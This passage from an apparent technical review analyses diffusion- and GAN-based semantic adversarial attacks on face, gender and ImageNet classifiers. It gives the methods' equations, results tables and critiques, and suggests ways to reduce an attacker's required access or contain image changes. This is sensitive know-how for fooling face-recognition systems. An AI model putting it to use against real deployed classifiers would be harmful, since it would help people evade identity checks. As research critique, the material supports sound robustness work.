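That makes no sense as a search, because each failed attempt would lead to a weaker one. If the mask consisted of ones and zeros, the first attempt would copy the donor's entire latent and generate a picture of the donor. The classifier had already labelled the donor correctly, so the attack would nearly always end on that attempt. But the attacks took about 15 attempts on average, and Wang and colleagues say they transplant only "a small portion" of the donor's features.

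$\delta$ is almost certainly meant to be a percentile cut-off, since that makes the whole description consistent. On this reading, the mask keeps the values above the $\delta$-th percentile, which are the largest $100-\delta$ per cent. It starts empty and grows, and the smaller steps near the flip keep it from copying more than necessary.

Suppose the importance map is this 4 × 4 grid:

$$\begin{bmatrix}0.1&0.2&0.2&0.1\\0.3&0.9&0.8&0.2\\0.2&0.6&0.7&0.1\\0.0&0.3&0.4&0.1\end{bmatrix}$$

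| Threshold $\delta$ | Cells in the mask if $\delta$ is a percentile | Cells in the mask if read literally |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | All 16 |
| 87.5 | 2 (0.9 and 0.8) | 14 |
| 75 | 4 (0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6) | 12 |

At $\delta=75$ the mask covers the four central cells. A binary mask replaces the kept values with 1, so those cells take the donor's noise unchanged. A soft mask keeps the values from the map and uses them as weights to mix the donor's noise with the source's. For example, if the source's noise is 1.2 and the donor's is −0.4 in the cell marked 0.6, a binary mask gives −0.4, while a soft one gives 0.4 × 1.2 + 0.6 × (−0.4) = 0.24.

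### What mixing does to the noise

This difference matters because the diffusion model expects $x_T$ to look like random noise with a variance of 1 everywhere. If the two latents are independent and each has a variance of 1, then at a position where the mask has the value $m$,

$$\text{Var}(\hat{x}_T)=(1-m)^2+m^2 .$$

| Mask value $m$ | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
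| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

A binary mask preserves the variance, but a soft mask lowers it by as much as half. The model wasn't trained on patches with such weak noise at this step, so it will probably draw them badly, for example with too little detail. Dividing the mixture by $\sqrt{(1-m)^2+m^2}$ corrects the variance. Real inverted latents aren't perfectly independent, but the effect is small. A correlation of 0.1 would raise the variance at $m=0.5$ from 0.50 to 0.55.

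Wang and colleagues appear to have used a soft mask, since they describe a threshold function that keeps the largest values and sets only the others to zero. The failures also suggest a soft mask. A growing binary mask would eventually copy practically the whole donor, and the classifier would then give the donor's label, yet between one and six of every 500 attacks failed. A limit on the number of tries could also explain these failures.

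A mask made by summing the two maps can reach 2 if each map runs from 0 to 1, which would give the source's noise a weight of −1 and the mixture a variance of 5. That should ruin the images, but masks built from the sum scored about the same as the others. The most likely explanation is that the mask is soft and was rescaled to stay between 0 and 1. If so, some of LM's loss of quality comes from a variance error that would be easy to correct.

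### Results on faces

The test used the same face classifier and the same number of photographs as Semantic Transformation (ST), and Wang and colleagues report these results:

| Map | Mask built from | ASR | FID | KID | Average queries | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Source | 98.8% | 65.84 | 0.015 | 15.33 | 20.96 |
| Grad-CAM | Donor | 99.2% | 64.38 | 0.014 | 15.21 | 18.89 |
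| Grad-CAM | Both | 99.0% | 65.47 | 0.014 | 14.65 | 20.81 |
| SimpleFullGrad | Source | 99.6% | 67.10 | 0.016 | 16.17 | 24.03 |
| SimpleFullGrad | Donor | 99.6% | 65.21 | 0.016 | 15.32 | 27.48 |
| SimpleFullGrad | Both | 99.8% | 65.67 | 0.015 | 14.73 | 23.77 |

The method nearly guarantees its high success rates. As it copies more of the donor image, the result looks more like the donor, and the classifier should eventually stop assigning the source image's label. The success rate therefore matters less than how much of the donor the method had to copy before the label changed.

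LM was the fastest attack in the comparison, though not by a huge margin, since the white-box version of ST that tunes only the weights took about 31 seconds. LM should save more memory than time, because it never backpropagates through the diffusion model.

Image quality is worse by FID, at 64 to 67 compared with 37 to 38 for white-box ST and 30.67 for the clean-image control.

LM and ST are closer on KID than on FID. LM scores 0.014 to 0.016 on KID, about the same as the 0.014 for ST when it tunes only the starting noise. One possible reason is FID's small-sample bias. If the reference set was the original photographs, more of that bias would cancel for ST's images than for LM's, which contain features from random donors. The real gap in realism may therefore be smaller than FID suggests.

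The criticism that Dai and colleagues make of optimising noise latents can't explain LM's poor FID, since LM does no optimisation at all.

### Do the importance maps make a difference?

All six versions perform almost identically. Wang and colleagues say this is because the features that identify a face (eyes, nose, chin, forehead) are usually in similar places, so the source's and donor's maps cover much the same area. That is plausible, but the results would be just as similar if the maps hardly mattered.

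The missing control is a random mask of the same size. When Srinivas and Fleuret tested saliency maps on VGG-16, a standard ImageNet classifier, they blacked out the pixels that each map ranked as most important. For several methods, this changed the output about as much as blacking out random pixels did, because the black dots disrupted the classifier wherever they fell. When they removed the *least* important pixels instead, FullGrad performed best. A patch of noise from another person's image could likewise disrupt a face classifier, whether or not it lands on an important feature.

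Wang and colleagues looked at how the threshold $\delta$ affects quality. At the same $\delta$, Grad-CAM masks gave better FID and KID than SimpleFullGrad masks, and they conclude that Grad-CAM is better at exposing "attackable areas". That doesn't follow from these scores, which show only that the Grad-CAM masks did less damage. Showing that they found better places to attack would require comparing success rates at the same threshold. Soft masks also make comparisons at the same threshold unequal, because two masks can keep the same number of positions and still copy different amounts of noise.

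The faces are probably least convincing when the mask covers only part of the image. An empty mask gives a reconstruction of the source and a full binary mask gives a reconstruction of the donor, and both should look like real people.

The method also depends on the two photographs being aligned. CelebA-HQ portraits put the face in roughly the same position, so copying a patch from one latent to the same place in another replaces one person's eye with the other's. With ordinary photographs, the same step might replace part of the sky with a wheel. Wang and colleagues report LM's results only for face identity. Their animal experiment involved classifying images as cats, dogs or wildlife, but the diffusion model could generate only dogs. A dog-only model is enough for ST, which edits a single photograph, but LM would need a donor photograph from another category.

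### Why changes spill outside the mask

Latent masking (LM) also changes the image outside the masked area. Wang and colleagues say the biggest changes mostly fall inside the mask, but they list the lack of precise control as LM's main limitation. They attribute this to noise added during sampling, but deterministic DDIM adds none.

The structure of the diffusion model is a better explanation. The U-Net's coarse inner layers make its prediction at each pixel depend on a large part of the image. The model repeats this prediction 40 times, so a change in one corner of the noise can affect the whole image. LM also makes its edit at the first step, before the model has settled the layout. If the new noise implies a face turned slightly to the left, the model has to adjust the hair and jaw to match.

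The mask is also coarse, because each Grad-CAM value covers a block of 32 × 32 pixels and resizing the map to the full image blurs the edges further. Inversion introduces small reconstruction errors across the entire photograph, which no mask can prevent.

An attacker could contain the spill by borrowing a trick from inpainting, which uses a diffusion model to fill in a missing part of a picture. During inversion, save the source's latent $x^s_t$ at every step. Then, after each sampling step, restore the source outside the mask:

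$$\hat{x}_{t-1}\leftarrow\hat m\odot\hat{x}_{t-1}+(1-\hat m)\odot x^s_{t-1}.$$

Wang and colleagues mention inpainting as a possible remedy for changes that spill outside the mask, but don't use it. Inpainting would also prevent some useful changes, such as adjusting the skin tone of the whole face to match a new nose, which hides the join.

### Is it still the same person?

An average of about 15 tries implies that the mask covered at least 14% of the image when the attack succeeded, since each failure lowers the threshold by at least one point. (The table labels the LM figure "average query", but the text describes it as an average threshold. If it is the share of the image in the mask, the answer is about the same.) In a 256 × 256 photograph, 14% is roughly 9,200 pixels, or a square 96 pixels wide, which is big enough to cover both eyes and the nose in a tightly cropped portrait.

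The masks select the features people use to recognise each other. ST penalises visible change through LPIPS, whereas LM keeps the face looking like the source only by stopping the loop as soon as the predicted label changes.

If the edited picture has the donor's eyes and nose and the classifier labels it as the donor, that looks more like a reasonable label for a composite face than an error. If the classifier names a third person who contributed nothing to the picture, it has clearly made a mistake. Wang and colleagues count both as successes and don't report how often each occurred, though they could have checked by simply comparing the new label with the donor's.

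A soft mask reduces the problem because it blends the donor's noise with the source's instead of replacing it. But a blend of two people may not look like either. Only the human test described earlier could show how many of the 494 to 499 successes are real, so LM's success rate is an upper limit until someone runs that test.

### What the attacker needs

LM takes little compute on the diffusion side, but as Wang and colleagues ran it, it is a white-box attack that needs quite a lot of access to the classifier. Grad-CAM requires the gradient of a class score with respect to the last convolutional layer, and SimpleFullGrad requires gradients from many layers. The threshold rule also uses the classifier's raw scores on every try.

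These requirements would be easy to loosen. An attacker could compute the maps on a surrogate classifier and lower the threshold by one point each time, so the target would only have to return a label. If the target also returns scores, the attacker could use occlusion, which means covering one patch of the photograph at a time and recording how far the score falls. Selvaraju and colleagues found that occlusion maps look very similar to Grad-CAM maps but take far more computation. An 8 × 8 grid would take 64 extra queries per photograph. A fixed mask over the middle of the picture might work without any map, since the important features of a face are nearly always in the same place.

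## Can named attributes such as eyebrows or a smile be adjusted to fool a classifier?

Yes, but in most published attacks the named attribute is only partly responsible for fooling the classifier. Semantic Transformation and Latent Masking give the attacker little control over what changes. An attribute attack starts from a list of attributes, such as "smile" and "eyebrows", and searches for settings that make the classifier err.

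### Attacks with labelled attributes

Early versions of this attack needed faces that people had already labelled. CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs, comes with labels for attributes such as eyeglasses and pale skin. A researcher can use these labels to train a generator $G(x,a)$ that takes a photograph $x$ and a short list of numbers $a$, one per attribute, and redraws the face to match. Changing a number gradually strengthens or weakens the corresponding attribute.

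In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019) changed only the sliders. Wang and colleagues use this attack as a baseline under the name AttAttack. Joshi's team connected the generator to a gender classifier with 99.7% accuracy and backpropagated from the classifier's scores to $a$. Most of their generators were Fader Networks, which learn an image code that contains as little as possible about the attributes, so the decoder has to get them from the sliders. They also tried the similar AttGAN. For comparison, they tried ten random slider settings per image and kept the most damaging one.

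| Generator | Sliders | Accuracy after gradient search | Accuracy after random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fader | Eyeglasses | 52% | 89% |
| Fader | Age | 35% | 96% |
| Fader | Nose shape | 14% | 90% |
| Fader | Eyeglasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3% | 89% |
| Fader | Age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1% | 81% |
| AttGAN | Eyeglasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| AttGAN | The same five, plus eyebrows | 39.4% | 40.4% |

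Three attribute sliders were enough to make the classifier fail almost completely. Joshi and colleagues point out that adding an eyebrow slider to the other five cut accuracy by about 30 points, but ten random guesses with those five had already lowered accuracy more than the gradient search did with all six. The gradient search worked badly on AttGAN, so the drop is weak evidence about the effect of eyebrows.

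The edits were also large. The biggest change to a single colour value was 1.74, apparently on a scale from −1 to 1, or 87% of the full range. One of the sliders adds a moustache. If a classifier labels a woman with an added moustache as a man, that appears in the table as an error, even if a person would have given the same label.

In *SemanticAdv*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019) tried the harder task of making a face-verification system accept a photograph of one person as a specific other person. They used 1,280 people and 17 attributes, mostly expressions and hair colours, that shouldn't affect identity. Adjusting one attribute between its old and new values worked for one person (0.08%).

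So they kept the attribute but gave the attack far more to adjust. The generator's encoder produces one feature map for the original face and another for the edited face (with blond hair, say). The attack mixes the two:

$$f^*=\beta\odot G_{\text{enc}}(x,c)+(1-\beta)\odot G_{\text{enc}}(x,c^{\text{new}}).$$

Here $c$ and $c^{\text{new}}$ are the old and new attribute settings, and $\beta$ contains a separate mixing proportion, between 0 and 1, for each value in the feature map. In a standard StarGAN, the generator they used, $\beta$ has about 200,000 proportions for a 112 × 112 image, which has only 37,632 colour values. A smoothness penalty keeps neighbouring proportions similar. This version succeeded 100% of the time.

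Making the hair blonder fooled the classifier only 0.08% of the time, but mixing features from the original and edited images raised the rate to 100%. The mixed image still shows a person with blonder hair, because every feature lies between the original and the edit. The classifier was fooled by the pattern of mixing, which does not correspond to any named attribute.

At a stricter matching threshold, the success rate fell below 50% for a slightly open mouth and arched eyebrows but stayed higher for pale skin and eyeglasses. Qiu and colleagues conclude that verification models are more robust to changes in local shape. Another possible explanation is that mixing can only change features that differ between the two versions of the face, and opening a mouth leaves most of the face unchanged.

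In a study with 77 people, participants picked the images from *SemanticAdv* as reasonable-looking in 39% of trials, compared with 30% for a standard pixel attack. Qiu and colleagues describe 39% as close to the 50% expected from guessing. This overstates how close the figures are, although they tested the attack at its strongest setting. The images also transferred well to Face++, a commercial service that the attack had never queried, which accepted 67.7% of them, compared with 56.1% for the best pixel attack.

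### Diffusion attacks without attributes

The first attacks to use diffusion models instead of GANs altered the noise latents during denoising and didn't use attributes.

*AdvDiffuser* does the following at each step:

1. Remove some noise, as in ordinary sampling.
2. Change the resulting latent by a few small gradient steps that raise the classifier's loss. An $\ell_2$ budget, smaller than the noise at that step, limits the total change.
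3. If there is an original photograph, add the matching amount of noise to it and blend it back in:

$$x_{t-1}=m\odot x^{\text{obj}}_{t-1}+(1-m)\odot\hat{x}_{t-1}.$$

The mask $m$ is a Grad-CAM map for the true label, scaled to the range 0 to 1. It protects the object and leaves the background open to attack.

On ImageNet, the attack reduced three classifiers trained to resist small perturbations to at most 0.6% accuracy. The images had an LPIPS distance of only 0.05 from the originals, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for a competition-winning attack. That is surprisingly close for a process that starts from random noise, and the repeated blending probably explains it. Even with a mask value of 0.05, the weight left on the first step's output after 400 steps is $0.95^{400}$, or about one billionth, so only areas where the mask is practically zero can drift far.

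The most robust CIFAR10 models kept about 10% to 12% accuracy against *AdvDiffuser*, which is not quite the near-100% success rate reported in its abstract. For faces generated from scratch, *AdvDiffuser* fooled a robust gender classifier 99.1% of the time with an FID of 8.4, compared with 91.1% and an FID of 15.6 for the GAN attack of Song, Kushman and colleagues.

Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, object to these gradient steps because they push the latents away from what the diffusion model expects. (This is a different Dai from the one behind *SemDiff*.) Their alternative comes from Bayes' rule. The probability of the next latent, given that the classifier will see the wrong label $y_a$, is proportional to its usual probability times the classifier's probability for $y_a$. To a first approximation, this just shifts the latent:

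$$x_{t-1}\leftarrow x_{t-1}+s\,\sigma_t^2\,\frac{\partial \ln q_a(x_{t-1})}{\partial x_{t-1}}.$$

Here $q_a(x)$ is the classifier's probability for $y_a$ on the image $x$, the constant $s$ sets the strength, and $\sigma_t$ is the size of the random noise at that step. The diffusion model receives the true label as an input, so it keeps drawing a mushroom, for example, while the shift moves the image towards some other label. When the picture is finished, the attack also updates the starting noise and samples again, with five rounds on ImageNet. A second constant, $r$, sets the strength of this update:

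$$x_T\leftarrow x_T+r\,\frac{\partial \ln q_a(x_0)}{\partial x_0}.$$

This method is much cruder than Semantic Transformation. It computes the gradient for the finished image and adds it directly to the starting noise, without backpropagating through the steps in between. It is faster than AdvDiffuser, taking 9.2 seconds per image compared with 38.6.

AdvDiff fooled a ResNet-50 on 99.8% of ImageNet images with an FID of 16.2, compared with 95.4% and an FID of 26.8 for AdvDiffuser. The unattacked diffusion model had an FID of 12.3. But the AdvDiff attack targeted a chosen label, while the AdvDiffuser attack was untargeted. The untargeted version of AdvDiff had an FID of 22.8, so its FID advantage is much smaller when both attacks are untargeted. Dai, Liang and Xiao also had to write their own version of AdvDiffuser, which got an LPIPS of 0.21, several times worse than in the original paper.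 The test conditions differed, but the discrepancy still makes the comparison hard to trust.

The Bayes argument also has a gap. It assumes that the classifier's probabilities are meaningful for noisy images, but Dai, Liang and Xiao themselves report that guidance has little effect in the early steps, when the image is noisiest.

### How SemDiff builds and combines attributes

*SemDiff* brings back the sliders, without the labelled photographs. The attacker writes a pair of texts for each attribute, such as "face" and "smiling face", and trains a small network $F_i$ to produce a shift in the bottleneck features. The network has just two layers, which treat each position in the feature map separately. The design is Kwon and colleagues', with one addition to the training loss:

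$$\mathcal{L}=\left(1-\frac{\Delta I\cdot\Delta T}{\|\Delta I\|\,\|\Delta T\|}\right)+\lambda_{\text{reg}}\,\big|\tilde P_t-P_t\big|+\lambda_{\text{adv}}\,\text{CE}\big(f(\tilde P_t),y_{\text{target}}\big).$$

$P_t$ is the running estimate of the clean image, and $\tilde P_t$ is the same estimate after the edit. In CLIP's features, $\Delta T$ is the change from one text to the other, and $\Delta I$ is the change from $P_t$ to $\tilde P_t$. The bracket is small when the two changes point the same way, and the middle term discourages large edits. The last term is new and uses the cross-entropy $\text{CE}(f(x),y)$, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that $f$ gives to label $y$. So if the attacker wants women's faces classified as male, the "smile" network is trained both to add a smile and to make the classifier label the face "male".

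After training, the attack adds up the shifts with adjustable weights, $\Delta h_t=\sum_i w_{it}F_i(h_t,t)$, and looks for the weights that minimise

$$\text{CE}\big(f(\tilde P_t),y_{\text{target}}\big)+\lambda_1\,\text{CE}\big(g(\tilde P_t),y_{\text{source}}\big)+\lambda_2\sum_i|w_{it}| .$$

The classifier $g$ is a second network, a VGG16, meant to keep the picture in its original class. The last term penalises large weights. Dai and colleagues set $\lambda_1=1$ and $\lambda_2=10$ for faces and animals, and $\lambda_1=2$ and $\lambda_2=15$ for ImageNet.

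The attack then runs like this:

1. Draw random starting noise and random weights.
2. Editing: in the early steps, apply the shifts, compute the loss on $\tilde P_t$ and update that step's weights once.
3. Denoising: run the middle steps normally.
4. Quality boosting: add fresh random noise in the last steps, as Kwon and colleagues do.
5. Stop if the classifier gives the target label. Otherwise go back to step 2, for up to 40 rounds.

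Editing ends roughly when the LPIPS distance between $P_t$ and the finished picture falls to 0.33, or somewhat later if the two texts are far apart in meaning. Each gradient passes through only one denoising step, so *SemDiff* avoids the memory problem that limited Semantic Transformation to 15 steps. Computing the loss on the noisy latent instead of the clean estimate lowered the success rate against ResNet-50 from 100% to 65.7% and worsened FID from 27.60 to 31.52.

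There is no original photograph here. The "original" is the picture that the model would have generated from the same noise without any edits.

### A worked example with two attributes

Suppose the model generates a woman's face, the attacker wants the classifier to label it "male", and the two attributes are a smile and bushy eyebrows. The probabilities below are invented, and the loss uses the settings for faces.

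| Smile weight | Eyebrow weight | $f$: male | $g$: female | CE for $f$ | CE for $g$ | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.999 | 9.21 | 0.00 | 0 | 9.21 |
| −0.60 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 6.0 | 6.46 |
| −0.25 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 4.5 | 4.91 |
| −0.60 | 0.60 | 0.999 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 1.20 | 12.0 | 13.20 |

The loss is lowest when the smile is slightly weaker and the eyebrows are slightly heavier. When both changes are large, the target classifier gives a probability close to 1 that the face is male, but $g$ also classifies it as male and the penalty more than doubles.

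Dai and colleagues intend the penalty to favour slight changes to several attributes over a big change to one, but it adds up absolute values, so one change of 0.4 gets the same penalty as two changes of 0.2. The pair of small changes has the lower loss in this table only because the invented numbers make it as effective as the single larger change. A penalty on squared weights would favour spreading the edit across attributes, since $0.4^2=0.16$ but $0.2^2+0.2^2=0.08$.

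The penalty is also heavy. If $f$ had given the unedited face a 2% chance of being male instead of 0.01%, the loss with no edit would have been 3.91, lower than for every attack in the table. The real attack can still work in such cases because the weights start at random values, with an average size of about 0.8, and the loop stops as soon as the label flips.

### Results on faces, animals and ImageNet

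The main test used 1,000 images per attack and two target classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer (ViT). There were four tasks:

- faces from CelebA-HQ: make women look male to the classifier, using a smile, youth, a tan, a strong jawline and bushy eyebrows
- AFHQ, a set of animal portraits: make dogs look like cats, using happiness and a cat's fur, nose and ears
- ImageNet churches: change the label by making the church old, wooden or dark
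- any ImageNet class: change the label using sunshine, fog and three kinds of blur

The GAN baseline is Song, Kushman and colleagues' attack with newer generators. Each cell gives the ASR, then the FID.

| Task | Target | AdvDiff | AdvDiffuser | GAN | SemDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | ResNet-50 | 100%, 28.81 | 100%, 28.33 | 93.2%, 38.75 | 100%, 27.60 |
| Faces | ViT | 100%, 22.70 | 100%, 22.21 | 95.0%, 39.61 | 100%, 19.77 |
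| Animals | ResNet-50 | 96.9%, 30.46 | 96.3%, 30.37 | 91.7%, 38.40 | 95.4%, 26.40 |
| Animals | ViT | 93.7%, 39.59 | 93.9%, 39.38 | 88.9%, 47.08 | 94.6%, 36.36 |
| Churches | ResNet-50 | 98.9%, 31.70 | 98.2%, 31.76 | 94.3%, 38.40 | 98.4%, 28.55 |
| Churches | ViT | 97.6%, 36.31 | 96.9%, 36.38 | 92.7%, 45.08 | 98.2%, 38.31 |
| Any class | ResNet-50 | 99.1%, 33.57 | 97.9%, 34.86 | 94.7%, 46.97 | 98.5%, 29.62 |
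| Any class | ViT | 98.3%, 35.31 | 97.2%, 34.23 | 83.4%, 41.30 | 97.4%, 28.05 |

The diffusion attacks all succeed about equally often. *SemDiff* has the best FID and KID in all of the eight comparisons except churches against the ViT, and the best BRISQUE score in all except faces against the ViT.

Some of these leads are tiny, and with only 1,000 images, the 0.73-point FID lead for faces against ResNet-50 is not meaningful by itself. Leading in seven of eight comparisons is better evidence, and the leads of 3 to 6 points on most other tasks are probably real. The table would be much easier to interpret with a row for unattacked images from the same diffusion models, because the generator and the small sample account for part of every FID score.

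AdvDiff and AdvDiffuser have almost the same scores throughout. One likely reason is that AdvDiffuser had no reference photograph, so its protective mask was switched off. If so, *SemDiff* beat a weaker form of AdvDiffuser than the one that got an LPIPS of 0.05 on ImageNet.

### Is the smile really a smile?

Dai and colleagues trained a second set of attribute networks without the adversarial training term to see how much that term contributes. These "clean" networks learn only what CLIP recognises as a smile or a jawline. The results are for face images tested against a ResNet-50 classifier.

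| Attributes | Training | ASR | FID | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | Adversarial | 100% | 27.60 | 0.174 |
| All five | Clean | 76.6% | 36.81 | 0.414 |
| Smile | Adversarial | 100% | 28.86 | 0.433 |
| Smile | Clean | 90.6% | 40.92 | 1.293 |
| Bushy eyebrows | Adversarial | 99.9% | 31.80 | 0.729 |
| Bushy eyebrows | Clean | 69.3% | 47.76 | 1.442 |
| Strong jawline | Adversarial | 99.2% | 29.59 | 0.503 |
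| Strong jawline | Clean | 45.6% | 33.48 | 1.270 |

Named attributes can be adjusted to fool a classifier. With the clean networks, changing only the smile fooled the classifier on nine out of ten faces, but this took large edits that damaged the images. The adversarial networks do better because they have learned something besides the attribute. Much as in *SemanticAdv*, the attribute's name describes the visible part of the change, but other changes also help fool the classifier.

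Dai and colleagues interpret the smaller weights as evidence that the image changed less. That doesn't necessarily follow, because each weight multiplies the network's output, and adversarial training may have made that output larger. The lower FID is better evidence for their interpretation.

The case for combining attributes is weaker than the paper suggests. An average weight of 0.174 across five attributes adds up to 0.87, twice the 0.433 that the adversarial smile needed alone. If the five shifts are equally long and at right angles to each other, the combined shift is at least 0.39 units long, only slightly shorter than the smile's 0.433. The smile alone also comes within 1.3 FID points of the combination and has a better BRISQUE score (25.24 against 26.59). On the clean networks, the smile alone had a higher success rate than all five attributes together. A good search over five attributes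 should do at least as well as the smile alone, because it could set the other four weights to zero. The single-attribute runs raised the weight until the label flipped, so the two setups differ in search method as well as in number of attributes.

The published list of prompts gives the target text for the eyebrow attribute as "person with busy eyebrows", presumably meaning "bushy". This may be a typing error only in the paper, but if CLIP received the same text, it is unclear what the network learned, and the attribute may not represent eyebrows at all.

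To explain the smile result, Dai and colleagues speculate that men in the dataset smile less than women, so removing a smile makes a face look male to the classifier. That shortcut would be a fully semantic weakness, one that a person could understand and check. But the ablation reports only the absolute size of the weights, so it doesn't confirm that the smiles shrank. A transfer test would help, because another gender classifier trained on similar faces should have the same bias about smiles, while a hidden pattern aimed at one ResNet-50 should work less well on it.

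### Can a second classifier stand in for a person?

Editing some of the chosen attributes could make the original label wrong. A dog with a cat's fur, nose and ears might look like a cat to people as well, and people also use a strong jawline and heavy eyebrows to judge gender. Fog and blur are much safer, since a teapot in fog is still a teapot. The main experiments with *SemDiff* include no human labels, so the second classifier, $g$, is the only check that the original label still applies.

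Dai and colleagues hypothesise that $g$ is relatively uncorrelated with the target $f$, but there are good reasons to doubt this. Both networks learned the same task, and images that fool one network often fool another, which is why transfer attacks work. Their own tests also suggest a correlation, because giving $g$ more influence led to larger weights and a higher FID. If fooling $f$ had no effect on $g$, keeping $g$ correct would have barely changed either measure.

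Even an uncorrelated $g$ would be an unreliable check, because the attack also uses its gradients. An optimiser that can find a hidden pattern to make $f$ output "male" can also find one to make $g$ output "female", whatever the face looks like. On ImageNet, $g$ mislabels 28% of unaltered test images. A third classifier not used in the optimisation would be a better check, but it would not replace asking people.

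The published algorithm doesn't enforce its own check. It stops as soon as $f$ outputs the target label, without checking the final output of $g$, so the success rates may include images that both classifiers place in the target class.

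## What can an attacker do without the classifier's gradients?

An attacker can often fool the target using gradients from a surrogate classifier, but this usually reduces image quality. If the target returns probabilities, a few hundred queries per image are enough to fool most standard ImageNet classifiers, with a much smaller loss of quality.

### Semantic Transformation with a borrowed classifier

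The black-box form of Semantic Transformation (ST) differs from the white-box form only in the loss term that rewards a change in the classifier's output. That term uses an Inception V3 network trained on ImageNet instead of the ResNet-18 face classifier under attack.

Wang and colleagues' attack is a hybrid of a transfer attack and a decision-based one. During fine-tuning, they query the target at least once per iteration to check its label, and continue until the label changes. In a pure transfer attack, they would have to guess when to stop because they couldn't query the target.

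These are the results on the face-identity task:

| What the attack tuned | ASR | FID | KID | Average iterations | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting noise only | 59.18% | 114.99 | 0.098 | 43.15 | 206.13 |
| Weights only | 100% | 96.88 | 0.068 | 11.73 | 66.57 |
| Both | 100% | 94.36 | 0.066 | 11.67 | 64.97 |

(With exactly 500 images, each success would count for 0.2 points, so a rate of 59.18% is impossible. That run apparently covered fewer images.)

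The white-box versions all had an FID below 38, so the loss of quality is large, even if attacking Inception inflates these scores somewhat.

Wang and colleagues blame the surrogate, which wasn't trained to tell faces apart. ImageNet has categories for wigs, sunglasses and bow ties, but none for individual people. Inception's gradients show how to change which object it detects, and the best way to do that may be to alter a collar or the background, so any effect on the person's identity is incidental. In their images, the black-box edits changed details more or less at random over a fairly large area, unlike the small, local white-box edits.

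The loop probably adds to the damage. The attack continues until the target's label flips, so a face whose label is slow to flip gets more distorted. The target must also assign every picture to one of 307 people, so almost any heavy damage should eventually change the label. Plain Gaussian blur made it mislabel 48% of unattacked photographs. The 100% success rate is therefore weak evidence that Inception's gradients contain anything useful about faces. A good control would run the same loop with random changes to the weights.

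The gender test makes image damage look even more likely as the explanation. When tuning both the noise and the weights, black-box ST fooled the gender classifier on 97.4% of images, while white-box ST fooled it on only 78.2%, even though the white-box attacker has more information. But the black-box images had an FID of 235, compared with 98 for the white-box ones. One possible reason is that a confident two-label classifier gives the white-box loss almost no gradient at the start, while Inception's output for a face is easy to shift, so the black-box attack can keep changing the image until little of it is intact.

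Wang and colleagues also tested whether the images fooled three networks not used in the attacks: ResNet-101, MNASNet 1.0 and DenseNet-121. Black-box ST transferred best, ahead of white-box ST, Latent Masking and the two GAN attacks. Wang and colleagues expected this because black-box ST doesn't depend on the exact details of the target. That may be part of the reason, but a badly deformed face should fool other classifiers too. A fair test of transfer would compare attacks at the same image quality.

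### Transfer attacks on latent diffusion models

Later transfer attacks mostly use Stable Diffusion and everyday photographs, where an ImageNet surrogate has at least learned the right task. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation*, describe a three-stage procedure that two of the best-known attacks, DiffAttack and ACA, have in common:

1. Use DDIM inversion to find a noise latent for the photograph. Then adjust the embedding of the empty prompt until the model can rebuild the photograph accurately.
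2. Change that one latent to raise the surrogate's loss on the finished picture.
3. Denoise the changed latent, usually with classifier-free guidance.

Classifier-free guidance makes the diffusion model follow its prompt more closely. At each step the network predicts the noise with the prompt $c$ and with the empty prompt $\varnothing$, then exaggerates the difference by a factor $w$:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)+w\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big].$$

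DiffAttack also targets the diffusion model itself. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this as distracting the model's attention. (This is a different Chen from the one behind the FID estimator.) A cross-attention map records how strongly each part of the picture is linked to a word in the prompt, so the map for "church" is normally brightest over the church. One term in DiffAttack's loss penalises the variance of this map, which spreads the attention evenly across the picture. The diffusion model serves as a kind of second surrogate, since other networks may also miss the church if the diffusion model can no longer locate it. Another term helps to preserve the layout by keeping the self-attention maps, which record how parts of the picture relate to each other, close to those of the original.

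ACA, short for "adversarial content attack", optimises the initial noise latent so that the result stays within the range of natural images the diffusion model has learned to generate. Its changes can be drastic, as expected from an edit to the initial noise. In Chen and colleagues' examples, ACA adds an extra aircraft to one photograph and redraws the surroundings of a van and a tank.

NatADiff generates an image from random noise instead of editing a photograph. It uses a prompt that names both the true class and a chosen wrong class, and steers the image with a surrogate classifier's gradients. It also uses time-travel sampling, which adds noise back to a partly finished image and denoises it again.

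Chen and colleagues compared these attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and eleven classifiers. For each target, they averaged the results over all the other networks used as surrogates. APA-GC, which uses preference alignment, was the strongest transfer attack.

| Attack | Average accuracy left | FID | LPIPS from original | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 57.8 | – | – |
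| DiffAttack | 39.4% | 65.4 | 0.143 | 18.3 |
| ACA | 38.6% | 64.8 | 0.386 | 115.3 |
| NatADiff | 34.3% | 66.1 | No original | 90.3 |
| APA-GC | 17.7% | 72.0 | 0.220 | 82.9 |

DiffAttack and ACA are almost equally effective and have almost the same FID, but ACA's images are much further from the originals, and FID doesn't measure that distance.

NatADiff's results are unusually even, with all eleven classifiers scoring between 30% and 38% accuracy despite their very different designs. This could mean the attack relies less on the quirks of its surrogate. But it could also be because some images really are halfway between two classes, since the prompt includes both. People would have to label the images to settle this.

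*Beyond Single-Point Perturbation* argues that changing a single latent works poorly in a multi-step process, because small errors accumulate as the model denoises the result. Its attack, HAM, changes the latent at each of the last 12 of 30 steps. After each change, it resets the mean and variance of every channel to match the clean latent at that step, so the network gets the kind of input it normally receives.

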